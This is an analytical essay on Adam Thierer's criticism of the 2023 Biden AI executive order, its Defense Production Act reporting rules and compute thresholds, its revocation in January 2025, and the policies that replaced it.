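# Adam Thierer on the Biden AI executive order, its repeal and the Trump AI Action Plan

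## The October 2023 order and what it asked of AI developers

Adam Thierer is a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He was an early critic of Executive Order 14110, the order on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. According to his staff page, the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*, he joined in 2022 after twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and had also run the Progress and Freedom Foundation and worked for the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Adam Smith Institute. He champions permissionless innovation. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a checklist for policymakers, Thierer and Wilt say that people should by default be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an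 invention will do serious harm, and that government should deal with any problems later. The opposite default, the precautionary principle, holds an invention back until its developers can show that it will harm nobody. Thierer and Wilt did allow targeted laws against harm that is "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible". In March 2023 Thierer applied the same choice to AI in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, arguing that precaution would treat algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent".

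An executive order is a written direction from the president to federal agencies. It can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, and set deadlines, without a vote in Congress. An order has the force of law only where the power behind it comes from the Constitution or from Congress, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. To put a duty on a private company, Biden therefore had to point to a statute, and Congress had passed no general law regulating AI. *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by James Lewis and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributed the White House's reliance on executive power to this failure to legislate. Biden had also used an executive order in August 2023 to limit US investment in Chinese AI with potential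 military and intelligence uses.

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, is 36 pages long. It opens with eight principles, covering safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Much of the rest assigns work to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for running red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws or dangerous abilities. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan tools for checking whether a model's output could help someone create a nuclear, chemical or biological threat.

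One chain of assignments in section 4.3 went further than guidance. The Secretary of Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. White House officials were then to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", through regulation or other action. Independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, fell outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden only encouraged them to consider doing the same. Lewis and colleagues at CSIS called the order "a kind of workplan as much as a rule", which is a fair description of most of it.

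### Section 4.2, step by step

Section 4.2 was the main exception, because its duties applied to private companies. Biden imposed these duties indirectly, by directing the Secretary of Commerce to set reporting requirements for the companies within 90 days.

Companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", potential dual-use foundation models had to report, as did any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster.

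A dual-use foundation model, in the 2023 order's definition, had all of these features:

- Its developers trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from raw data without human labels).
- It contained at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level, or could easily do so after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

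The definition gave examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

Developers of these models had to keep the government informed about current and planned training, including its physical and digital security. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the learned parameters, which would let a thief run a copy of the model) and how the company protected them. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance and describe what they had done to fix any problems. Until NIST had written that guidance, companies had to share the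 results of any tests they had run on a few named subjects: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the potential for a model to copy or spread itself.

Owners of large clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power. Subsection 4.2(a) did not require companies to obtain approval before training or releasing a model, nor did it set a minimum test score for models.

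Which models and clusters counted was a technical question, and Biden left it to the Secretary of Commerce to settle and keep up to date. In the meantime the Federal Register text set interim thresholds. These counted operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication or one addition:

- For models in general, training that used more than 10^26 operations.
- For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations, a line a thousand times lower.
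- For clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, from machines in a single data center linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

The order's interim thresholds applied to "any model" that exceeded them, but the required disclosures concerned only dual-use foundation models. Morrison Foerster suggested that the drafters probably assumed any model above the thresholds would meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

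Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations. Morrison Foerster took that figure from OpenAI's own paper. The general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was about 318 times as high, so a developer could have trained a model with 300 times as much computing power as GPT-3 without having to report it under that threshold. At full speed, a cluster that exactly met the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would finish GPT-3's training in about 52 minutes and reach 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of a machine's theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of that maximum, a run on the same cluster would exceed the reporting threshold if it lasted more than 29 days.

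Whether a training run exceeded a threshold could depend on the kind of data. If OpenAI had used GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train mainly on DNA or protein sequences, the run would have been about three times the biological threshold.

The White House meant the general threshold for future models. Morrison Foerster cited a *Time* report that a Biden administration official had said current models would fall below the threshold and the next generation of leading models would likely exceed it. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies that would have to report on their future large models.

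### The legal footing

Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct, fund and gather information from industry for national defense. Three of its original seven titles remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) explains how they work.

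Under Title I, the government can issue priority orders, which require a company to perform a defense contract ahead of its other business. In some circumstances it can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The Act's reputation for commandeering industry comes from this title, although most uses of it are routine. The Defense Department alone places about 300,000 priority orders a year.

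Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies so that companies build capacity the market would not otherwise supply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Biden administration used these incentives to encourage companies to build factories for tests and medical gloves.

Section 705, one of the general provisions in Title VII, is codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally uses this power to survey defense industries, on subjects ranging from rare earth elements to underwater acoustics.

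The reporting requirements rested on section 705 and involved no priority orders or production money. Section 4.2 of the order cited only the Act as a whole. Commerce explained the specific basis in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), noting that the power to obtain information expressly extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

AI was not entirely new to such studies, since BIS had listed an assessment of the American AI industry in 1994. In 2021, Baker had suggested that the government could use section 705 to collect information about AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He expected "challenge and controversy" if it went beyond the traditional defense contractors, and recalled that President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that the section could intrude on American businesses in peacetime. Whether the DPA authorized Biden's use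 of it became one of Thierer's main points of dispute.

Section 4.2 also set out separate duties concerning foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large AI model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. American providers would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked their customers' identities. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based these duties on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than the DPA, so objections to his use of the DPA do not apply to them. The Act gives a president economic powers during a declared national emergency, in this case one dating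 from April 2015 that concerned foreign cyberattacks.

### What Commerce had done by the end of 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce did not publish a rule on the subject until months later.

The draft rule appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September, with a month for public comment. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), officials described the January survey as a pilot, and Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the new rule as a continuation of the bureau's long practice of surveying defense industries.

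Commerce justified the rule by the needs of the defense industry. It reasoned that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know how many American companies could supply such models, whether the models were reliable enough for settings where an accident could kill, and how well they would withstand attack. It also wanted the results of tests for dangerous abilities, so that it could prepare for adversaries who might use the same technology.

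Quarterly notifications would have replaced the survey. A company would email BIS each quarter if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire or develop a cluster above the threshold, within the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After a notification, a company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

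The draft departed from section 4.2 in several details:

- **Networking.** Commerce raised the networking speed in the cluster threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center.
- **Chip speed.** Commerce specified that the maximum speed of a cluster be measured "without sparsity", meaning without credit for a shortcut in which chips skip over zeros. On the speed that Morrison Foerster quoted for Nvidia's H100 chip, about 50,500 chips would reach the cluster threshold. That speed assumes the shortcut, and without it the number roughly doubles.
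- **Biological models.** Commerce left these to a separate survey.
- **Questions.** To the three subjects in Biden's list for model developers, Commerce added a fourth, open-ended one: other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about risks to national security.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected answering to take new respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total, or some 330 hours each if there were 15. Commerce wrote in the Federal Register notice that the computing threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It would treat the answers as confidential under section 705.

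The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which drew on a copy from 15 November. Commerce had not issued a final version by the end of the year, three weeks before Trump revoked the 2023 order.

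## 2023 to 2024: Thierer's case against the order

Thierer published his first response, *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, through the R Street Institute on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order. On 21 March 2024 he presented his argument as one of four witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". He argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act, treated new AI as suspect before it hurt anyone, and given agencies a way to regulate the technology without a vote in Congress.

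### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

In the article Thierer said only that the order stretched the Act, but by March he was telling Congress that it "flips the Defense Production Act on its head", turning a law meant to encourage production into one meant to curtail some kinds of AI. He quoted a letter that twenty state attorneys general had sent to the Commerce Department in February. According to the Utah Attorney General, whose office led the effort, they argued that the Act lets a president order materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a technology. In a passage that Fox News quoted, they also called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was building AI models and putting pressure on them. That accusation is about motive, so it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the text of section 4.2.

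Neil Chilson (2024), a witness who had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a fuller legal argument in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. He gave three reasons why the Act could not support section 4.2. First, the Act exists to spur defense production, but the new duties would produce only filings. Second, the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills. Third, the Act grants emergency power, but Biden had named no emergency and set no end date.

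The point about emergencies is the weakest of these, because the Act refers to meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Those words appear in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a more careful paper by Ashley Mehra from the Mercatus Center, Thierer's former employer. Mehra conceded that section 705 is the plausible basis for the reporting requirements and that its language is broad. But the president may use it only to enforce or administer the Act, whose purpose is to keep goods and services available for national defense. Congress defined national defense by listing programs such as military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra found no clear connection between that list and Biden's worries about bias, fraud or lost jobs, and added that AI was not in short supply.

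The reply is that the Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and that officials had been doing so for decades. Thierer seems not to have known this. At the hearing, Representative Tim Burchett asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. "Not that I am aware of," Thierer answered, according to the transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). Yet GAO, Congress's audit office, lists industry surveys among the Act's ordinary uses. Chilson told Burchett that he knew of no earlier case either, although he wrote in his own statement that officials most commonly use section 705 to assess the industrial base.

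Commerce based its case on this practice. In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, it pointed out that the Act links the international competitiveness of American industry to national defense. It planned to collect the AI reports under its existing approval for industry surveys, most of which ask about production, supply chains, and research and development.

So the government did have the power to ask questions, and the dispute is over their purpose. Surveys of this kind normally help officials decide where to pay for more capacity. Commerce gave a similar reason for wanting red-team results, saying they would show whether the defense industry needed investment to get safe models or to counter dangerous ones. The link to national defense is less direct than in a survey of rare earth suppliers, but it exists. Mehra's own recommendations also leave room for this reasoning. Mehra thought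 a future order could lawfully make developers test their models against hostile uses such as cyberattacks on defense networks, and that courts would probably defer to a president who demanded reports of security flaws to guard against foreign adversaries. On that view, Biden's mistake was largely that his justification was too broad.

Thierer's word "curtail" is harder to defend, because section 4.2 did not limit what a company could train or release. Chilson suggested at the hearing that a duty to report might still hold companies back, since some might keep their models small to stay under the threshold. But Commerce expected so little paperwork that it is hard to imagine a leading developer giving up a better model just to avoid it.

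No court appears to have decided the question. In November 2023 the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) raised the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in an old statute unless Congress clearly granted it. Thierer cited a lawsuit that the AFP Foundation, a conservative group, announced in January 2024. A year later Mehra still described judicial review as a possibility and admitted that nobody had a dollar figure for the cost of compliance. Commerce's total of 5,000 hours a year would have made it harder to argue that the power had great economic significance. Trump then revoked the order, leaving nothing to challenge.

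### A duty to notify

Thierer's article described the reporting duty by quoting the White House's summary, which said that companies developing "any foundation model that poses a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health had to notify the government and share the results of all their red-team safety tests. On its own, that wording could cover any developer whose model an official considered a serious risk. The order itself was much narrower, because almost every model in use even in September 2024 fell below its interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

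Thierer wrote the article, which the R Street Institute labeled as breaking news, within hours of the announcement, so his reliance on the press summary is understandable. But he did not mention the thresholds in his testimony either, when the full text had been public for almost five months. He testified that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", the phrase he had used against precautionary regulation in general.

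The phrase fits a licensing system, in which a developer must show that a product is safe before selling it. Under section 4.2, a developer didn't have to prove safety and could continue regardless of what it reported. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* has the same problem when it uses the phrase "backdoor licensing regime", because nobody needed a license. The criticism applies better to a passage on health care that Chilson picked out, in which Biden told the health department to work out how to assess the quality of AI tools in medicine, including before they reached the market. That resembles a precautionary rule, although, as Chilson noted, the United States already regulates devices in this field.

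Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute made a more defensible version of the claim at the hearing. She said that even where the order was vague, it signaled to developers and investors that the government expected them to ask permission first. Such a signal could discourage investment without forbidding anything, but neither she nor Thierer offered a measure of the effect.

The critics had a stronger point about the security risk the reports carried. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, a collection of short reactions, John Villasenor warned that Commerce would be assembling a target list for foreign hackers, showing where the large computing clusters were, who held the weights of the most capable models, and how companies protected them. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, took up this concern and recalled that hackers had broken into the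 Commerce Secretary's own email the year before. Thierer said no when asked whether Commerce could keep the data from China. Commerce later promised confidentiality, which would have bound its own officials but could not have stopped hackers from stealing the data. The department seems to have known this, since it asked for advice on how to store the reports.

### Outputs, not inputs

Thierer wanted regulators to focus on what AI systems do rather than how they are built. He attached ten principles for Congress to his testimony, the fourth of which is that policy should address "algorithmic outputs or outcomes, not inputs or processes". He credited the idea partly to Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House task force on AI. Under this approach, officials would use their existing consumer protection, anti-fraud and recall powers against a fraudulent chatbot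 or an unsafe product, whatever the size of the model behind it.

A computing threshold is a pure input rule. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it to sort insurance claims, while another uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers. Commerce's draft rule would have required only the first company to send a notification. Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, in the October 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

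Later events have borne out part of this criticism. Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In 2023 officials had expected the next generation of leading models to exceed that threshold, but better algorithms produced much of the improvement they had expected from more computing. If the 2023 order had survived with its threshold unchanged, Anthropic could have released several of the world's most capable models without reaching it.

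This supports Thierer's principle, since the threshold turned out to be a poor guide to a model's ability, as he would have predicted. But it was a poor guide because powerful models fell below it, so the burden on developers would have been lighter than he feared. Computing power was still worth measuring. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the separate duty to report large clusters would have shown the government who had it.

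Biden had also told Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date, so the department could have lowered the figure. But in the Federal Register notice, Commerce predicted that advances in AI would bring more companies over the threshold, and that revisions might limit how many more it had to cover. Covering the Claude models of 2026 would have required lowering the threshold, which would also have brought in weaker models from less efficient developers who had used just as much computing. That would have made the rule closer to the one Thierer was warning about.

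His principle of judging a system by its real-world outcomes also has a gap. It suits a biased hiring tool, since someone can complain and a regulator can order a remedy, but it works badly for help with a biological weapon, where the first outcome may be an epidemic. Thierer and Wilt had made an exception for catastrophic and irreversible harm, but only if the danger was also clear and immediate. Section 4.2 mixed the two approaches by using computing power to determine who had to report, while much of what they reported was evidence of what their models could do. Thierer noted in his article that developers already ran red-team tests regularly, but he objected to the government formalizing them. He never explained how else officials would learn of a dangerous ability before someone used it.

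AI companies are now also looking for a better trigger. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss this way, and it doesn't measure what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning. By Thierer's standard, loss would be another measure of the process.

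### Back-door regulation

The third charge concerned the rest of the order, which mostly asked agencies for plans and guidance. Thierer told a reporter that "Biden's EO is a blueprint for back door computing regulation", in a comment reprinted in the R Street Institute's *Not Much ‘Intelligence’ in Biden’s AI Executive Order, Experts Say*. In his own article, he described three routes to such regulation.

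Thierer had no quarrel with agencies using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a guide, but he feared that they would gradually turn a voluntary, flexible document into a set of requirements, and that the lack of action in Congress would make this easier. He was also concerned about the FTC, which can already punish unfair and deceptive practices in almost any market. He thought Biden's encouragement to look harder at AI invited the agency to harass developers, especially under Lina Khan, its chair at the time.

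The remaining route was federal purchasing. The government spends so much on digital systems that it can influence how companies build them by setting conditions on grants and contracts. In 2023 Thierer warned against "rigging procurement rules" to reach political ends, a warning that would apply equally to Trump's later order on AI procurement. Supporters of the 2023 order also expected this mechanism to work. Cameron Kerry, writing in the Brookings collection, thought the agencies' new practices would carry over to federal contractors and research grantees.

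Chilson explained how guidance can acquire legal force while remaining officially voluntary. If a company falsely claims to follow a standard, the FTC may have a case for deception. After a data breach, the FTC often compares a company's conduct with established best practices to decide whether the company acted unfairly, so ignoring optional advice becomes expensive. Courts could also adopt NIST's testing standards as the measure of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. Chilson counted 32 new guidance documents among the order's 136 deliverables, against 11 proposed regulations.

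The best evidence for Thierer's suspicion is a passage he did not cite, the plan in section 4.3 to "mandate" safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. There Biden said openly that voluntary guidance should become binding, at least in part. But he could not create the power to do this, and each agency would have needed its own statute. Thierer himself wrote that it was unclear how far the agencies' authority would stretch.

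Thierer gave few details about what agencies were already doing. When a member of the subcommittee asked whether a planned AI task force at the health department could lead to more regulations, he replied that "we were already seeing it", and then cited the number of federal departments interested in AI. Neither he nor Chilson named an agency that had made the NIST framework compulsory for private developers. Witnesses described preparatory work: NIST had gathered a consortium to develop best practices, the White House budget office had issued guidance for the government's own use of AI, and another Commerce agency was studying models whose weights anyone can download. Commerce's survey of January 2024, the binding demand that AI developers received before 2025, relied on the Defense Production Act and not on voluntary guidance.

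Other critics thought the same provisions did too little. Mark MacCarthy, also writing for Brookings, found "pretty slim pickings" outside national security. He observed that many agencies were to write optional standards, and that the planned standards for labeling AI-generated content would apply only to the government. Thierer and MacCarthy disagreed more about how officials would use the order than about what it said, and Trump revoked it before there was much evidence to show who was right.

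### What Thierer wanted, and the case for the order

Thierer did not reject everything. He called the plan to ease visas for skilled immigrants "much-needed" and went through the cybersecurity measures without criticizing them. In March he told the subcommittee that some other provisions were "more reasonable". But he wanted Congress to replace the order's approach with a framework in four parts, which Thierer set out as follows:

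- It would be flexible and based on risk, relying on standards that companies, officials and others negotiate and keep revising.
- It would use the powers that existing agencies hold over their own sectors, with no new regulator for AI.
- It would preempt state and local AI laws that conflict with one another.
- It would give developers a green light by default.

Thierer's model was the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which he credits for American dominance of the internet industry. As evidence, he told the subcommittee that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, while it was hard to name a European one. The figure supports the claim of dominance, but Huddleston, who drew the same comparison with Europe, acknowledged that many other factors contributed to it.

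Preemption was the part most likely to divide his own side. A Republican member, Eric Burlison, asked whether it would be better to let the states experiment. Thierer answered, "It depends on the rules," and pointed out that the country's leading law on AI in hiring came from New York City. His written principles are more cautious than the four-part summary. In them, he accepts that Congress cannot displace every state AI law and suggests that preemption would be easier for driverless cars and drones than for insurance, policing or schools.

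Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order most forcefully at the hearing. He agreed that Congress should lead, but said that the current Congress had passed only 31 laws, about half of them to name post offices, and that none of the AI bills before it had become law. Because the subject was urgent and Congress was not acting, the president had "actually done what Congress ought to do", he said. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, the Democrats' witness, added that clear guidance would give companies certainty and so help them innovate. She described the order as preparation, built on years of consultation and on voluntary commitments from leading AI companies.

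Congress's slowness was a persuasive reason for Biden to act, and Thierer wrote little in his article about what the government should do about dangerous models in the meantime. But the argument fails legally. William Timmons, a Republican on the subcommittee, correctly answered that slowness in Congress does not entitle a president to legislate. Biden needed statutory authority however slowly Congress moved. Turner Lee partly conceded this when she said that he had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted. Commerce published a better legal defense six months later, based on section 705 and the needs of the defense industry.

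Mace also asked whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand sensitive plans from companies in any new technology. Thierer said yes, "and we should avoid it for that reason". The concern remained relevant after Biden left office, as the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against an AI company in 2026. Thierer also had a more practical reason to prefer a statute. In a footnote to his testimony, he wrote that another president could change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen".

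## January 2025: the order is revoked

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel the 2023 order on his first day back in office. The Republican Party included the promise in its July 2024 platform, which called the order "dangerous" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Thierer told the *Washington Examiner* that the pledge was an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to act alone. "The White House should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree," he said, according to the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

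Thierer and the party both wanted the order repealed, but for somewhat different reasons. He objected mainly to precautionary regulation and to Biden's use of old statutes, while Trump linked the repeal to a ban on using AI to censor Americans. The 2023 order didn't restrict speech, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* pointed out.

After the November election, Thierer fully expected Trump to repeal and replace the order and to restrain federal agencies, according to The Washington Times (2024). The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024) made the same forecast in more detail. It predicted that Trump would probably keep some of Biden's work, including cybersecurity guidelines, efforts to use AI in government services and some national security recommendations. It also warned that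 conservative campaigns against "woke AI", though well-intended, could drag AI policy into the culture wars. In Nextgov's *Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order* (2024), Thierer said that much would depend on whom Trump chose to lead AI policy and run the agencies.

### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it 59th among 78 entries. In the opening section, he attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI. He also told two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

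Trump left two newer Biden orders in force, one on AI data centers and one on cybersecurity. The law firm Wiley noted this two days after the revocation in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).

On 23 January Trump signed a short order devoted to AI, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set a national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It placed no duties on AI companies. Instead, Trump gave officials three tasks:

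- **A plan.** His advisers on science, AI and national security had 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan for achieving the policy.
- **A review.** The same advisers were to start "immediately" on a review of everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.
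- **New guidance for agencies.** The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on the government's own use and purchase of AI.

Thierer and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* both described the order as setting up a 180-day review. The order's 180-day deadline applies only to the action plan, and the review has no end date.

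The order gave few details about what would replace Biden's policies. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Gastfriend, who ran the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

### Thierer's response

Thierer published his response through the R Street Institute the same week. He wrote that Trump had "rightly hit the reset button" and returned AI policy to "a more sensible and constitutional footing".

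Thierer argued that Biden's approach was "fundamentally fear-based" and treated AI as a set of dangers to avoid. Trump's stated goal of dominance and human flourishing, he said, showed a culture that welcomed innovation. "Fear-based" fairly describes some of Biden's language but leaves out part of the policy. The alarming phrases Thierer quoted, such as "unsafe, ineffective, or biased", came from Biden's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 policy document, rather than from the 2023 order. The order also has gloomy passages, including a warning that irresponsible uses of AI had deepened existing inequities. But it made innovation and competition one of its eight principles, and Thierer had praised its plan to ease visas for skilled immigrants.

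Thierer looked to Trump's first term for a replacement. In 2019 Trump had signed an order promoting AI research and fewer barriers to AI use, and in 2020 the budget office followed it with guidance on regulating AI. The guidance told agencies to avoid needless limits on innovation and not to hold AI to "an impossibly high standard". It also told them to consider whether to refrain from new rules, whether to use alternatives such as voluntary standards and pilot programs, and how to deal with inconsistent or burdensome state laws. The guidance was close to what Thierer had asked Congress for in 2024, and he thought the new budget office could start from it.

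The proposal had a practical problem. The 2020 guidance was about how agencies should regulate AI outside the government, while Biden's memos, M-24-10 and M-24-18, were about how agencies should use and buy AI themselves. Bringing back the earlier guidance might have discouraged new regulation, but it would not have covered what a veterans' hospital should check before using AI to help diagnose patients.

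Thierer argued that Biden had "pushed too far, too fast on AI regulation". But he warned that much of the "bureaucratic baggage" would be difficult to deal with, that many policies would remain after the revocation, and that Trump might choose to keep some of them.

### What ended and what remained

The repeal immediately ended the duty to report safety-test results, according to *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie's statement for Gastfriend's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that proposed rules under the order had also stopped. Commerce's draft rule on quarterly notifications therefore went no further. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that Trump had separately frozen new regulations across the government while his officials reviewed them.

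Most of the order's other assignments were already complete. Wiley noted that the Biden administration had reported meeting its goals, apart from a few tasks due in 2025. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Inquirer that the reports were written, that anyone could build on them, and that the order's work was done "whether or not it's rescinded". The Council on Foreign Relations also judged that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact", and expected the review of agencies' actions to matter more.

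That judgment is sound for a report an agency had already published, but not for a continuing duty. A developer planning a larger model in 2025 would have had to tell Commerce about it, but after 20 January it no longer had to. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the repeal as reversing both the infrastructure Biden had created for testing leading models and his direction that the government adopt AI.

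The reporting duty was the government's only general requirement for developers to disclose safety tests on leading models, so after the repeal the government depended largely on what companies agreed to share. The Inquirer found that little was publicly known about how the confidential exchanges had worked, which makes their value hard to judge. Since almost no model in use in 2024 exceeded the order's threshold, the government probably lost mainly information about later models, and even some of the most capable of those would have fallen below the threshold.

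Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that the repeal would encourage companies to pause safety measures. He told the IAPP that the country was now in a "live experiment" on the industry's claim that voluntary measures were enough. The government's testing of AI models was still voluntary in 2026. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finalized a framework for the testing that August but had not made it public by September.

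The budget office memos stayed in effect for a time after the order was revoked. M-24-10, from March 2024, required agencies to assess and reduce risks when their use of AI could affect people's safety or rights. Vice President Kamala Harris gave the example of a veterans' hospital, which would have to show that its AI didn't produce racially biased diagnoses before using it. M-24-18, issued that October, added rules for buying AI.

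Thierer described Biden's memos as a way to "micromanage AI developments" without a comprehensive law from Congress. Congress had not passed such a law, but it had legislated on the government's own AI. Nextgov reported that the memos also implemented two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. These statutes gave the memos a firmer legal basis than Thierer suggested. His objection makes more sense as a version of his earlier worry about federal purchasing.

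In April 2025 the budget office replaced the two memos with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. They put more weight on fast adoption, but kept the agencies' chief AI officers and still required safeguards, including testing before deployment, for "high-impact" uses. Before the repeal, Venkatasubramanian had warned that if Trump removed the guidance, "we will have no protections at all". The outcome was closer to what R Street had expected in November, which was that Trump would change Biden's policy but keep parts of it.

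### The AI Safety Institute without a law

Thierer expected one part of Biden's legacy, the AI Safety Institute, to be harder to deal with. After the 2023 order, the Commerce Department had set it up within NIST to test AI models. The order did not list the institute, so revoking the order didn't abolish it. Trump's order of 23 January didn't mention it either.

Thierer acknowledged that some people in Congress and industry wanted such a body, especially to negotiate with similar institutes abroad. But he did not think the executive branch should create one by itself. He said Trump should insist that Congress "do its job" and authorize the institute if lawmakers thought it necessary, which would let them define its powers.

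In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an industry letter asking Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year, but the legislation failed, according to the DC Journal. Both companies already had agreements to work with the institute on research and testing.

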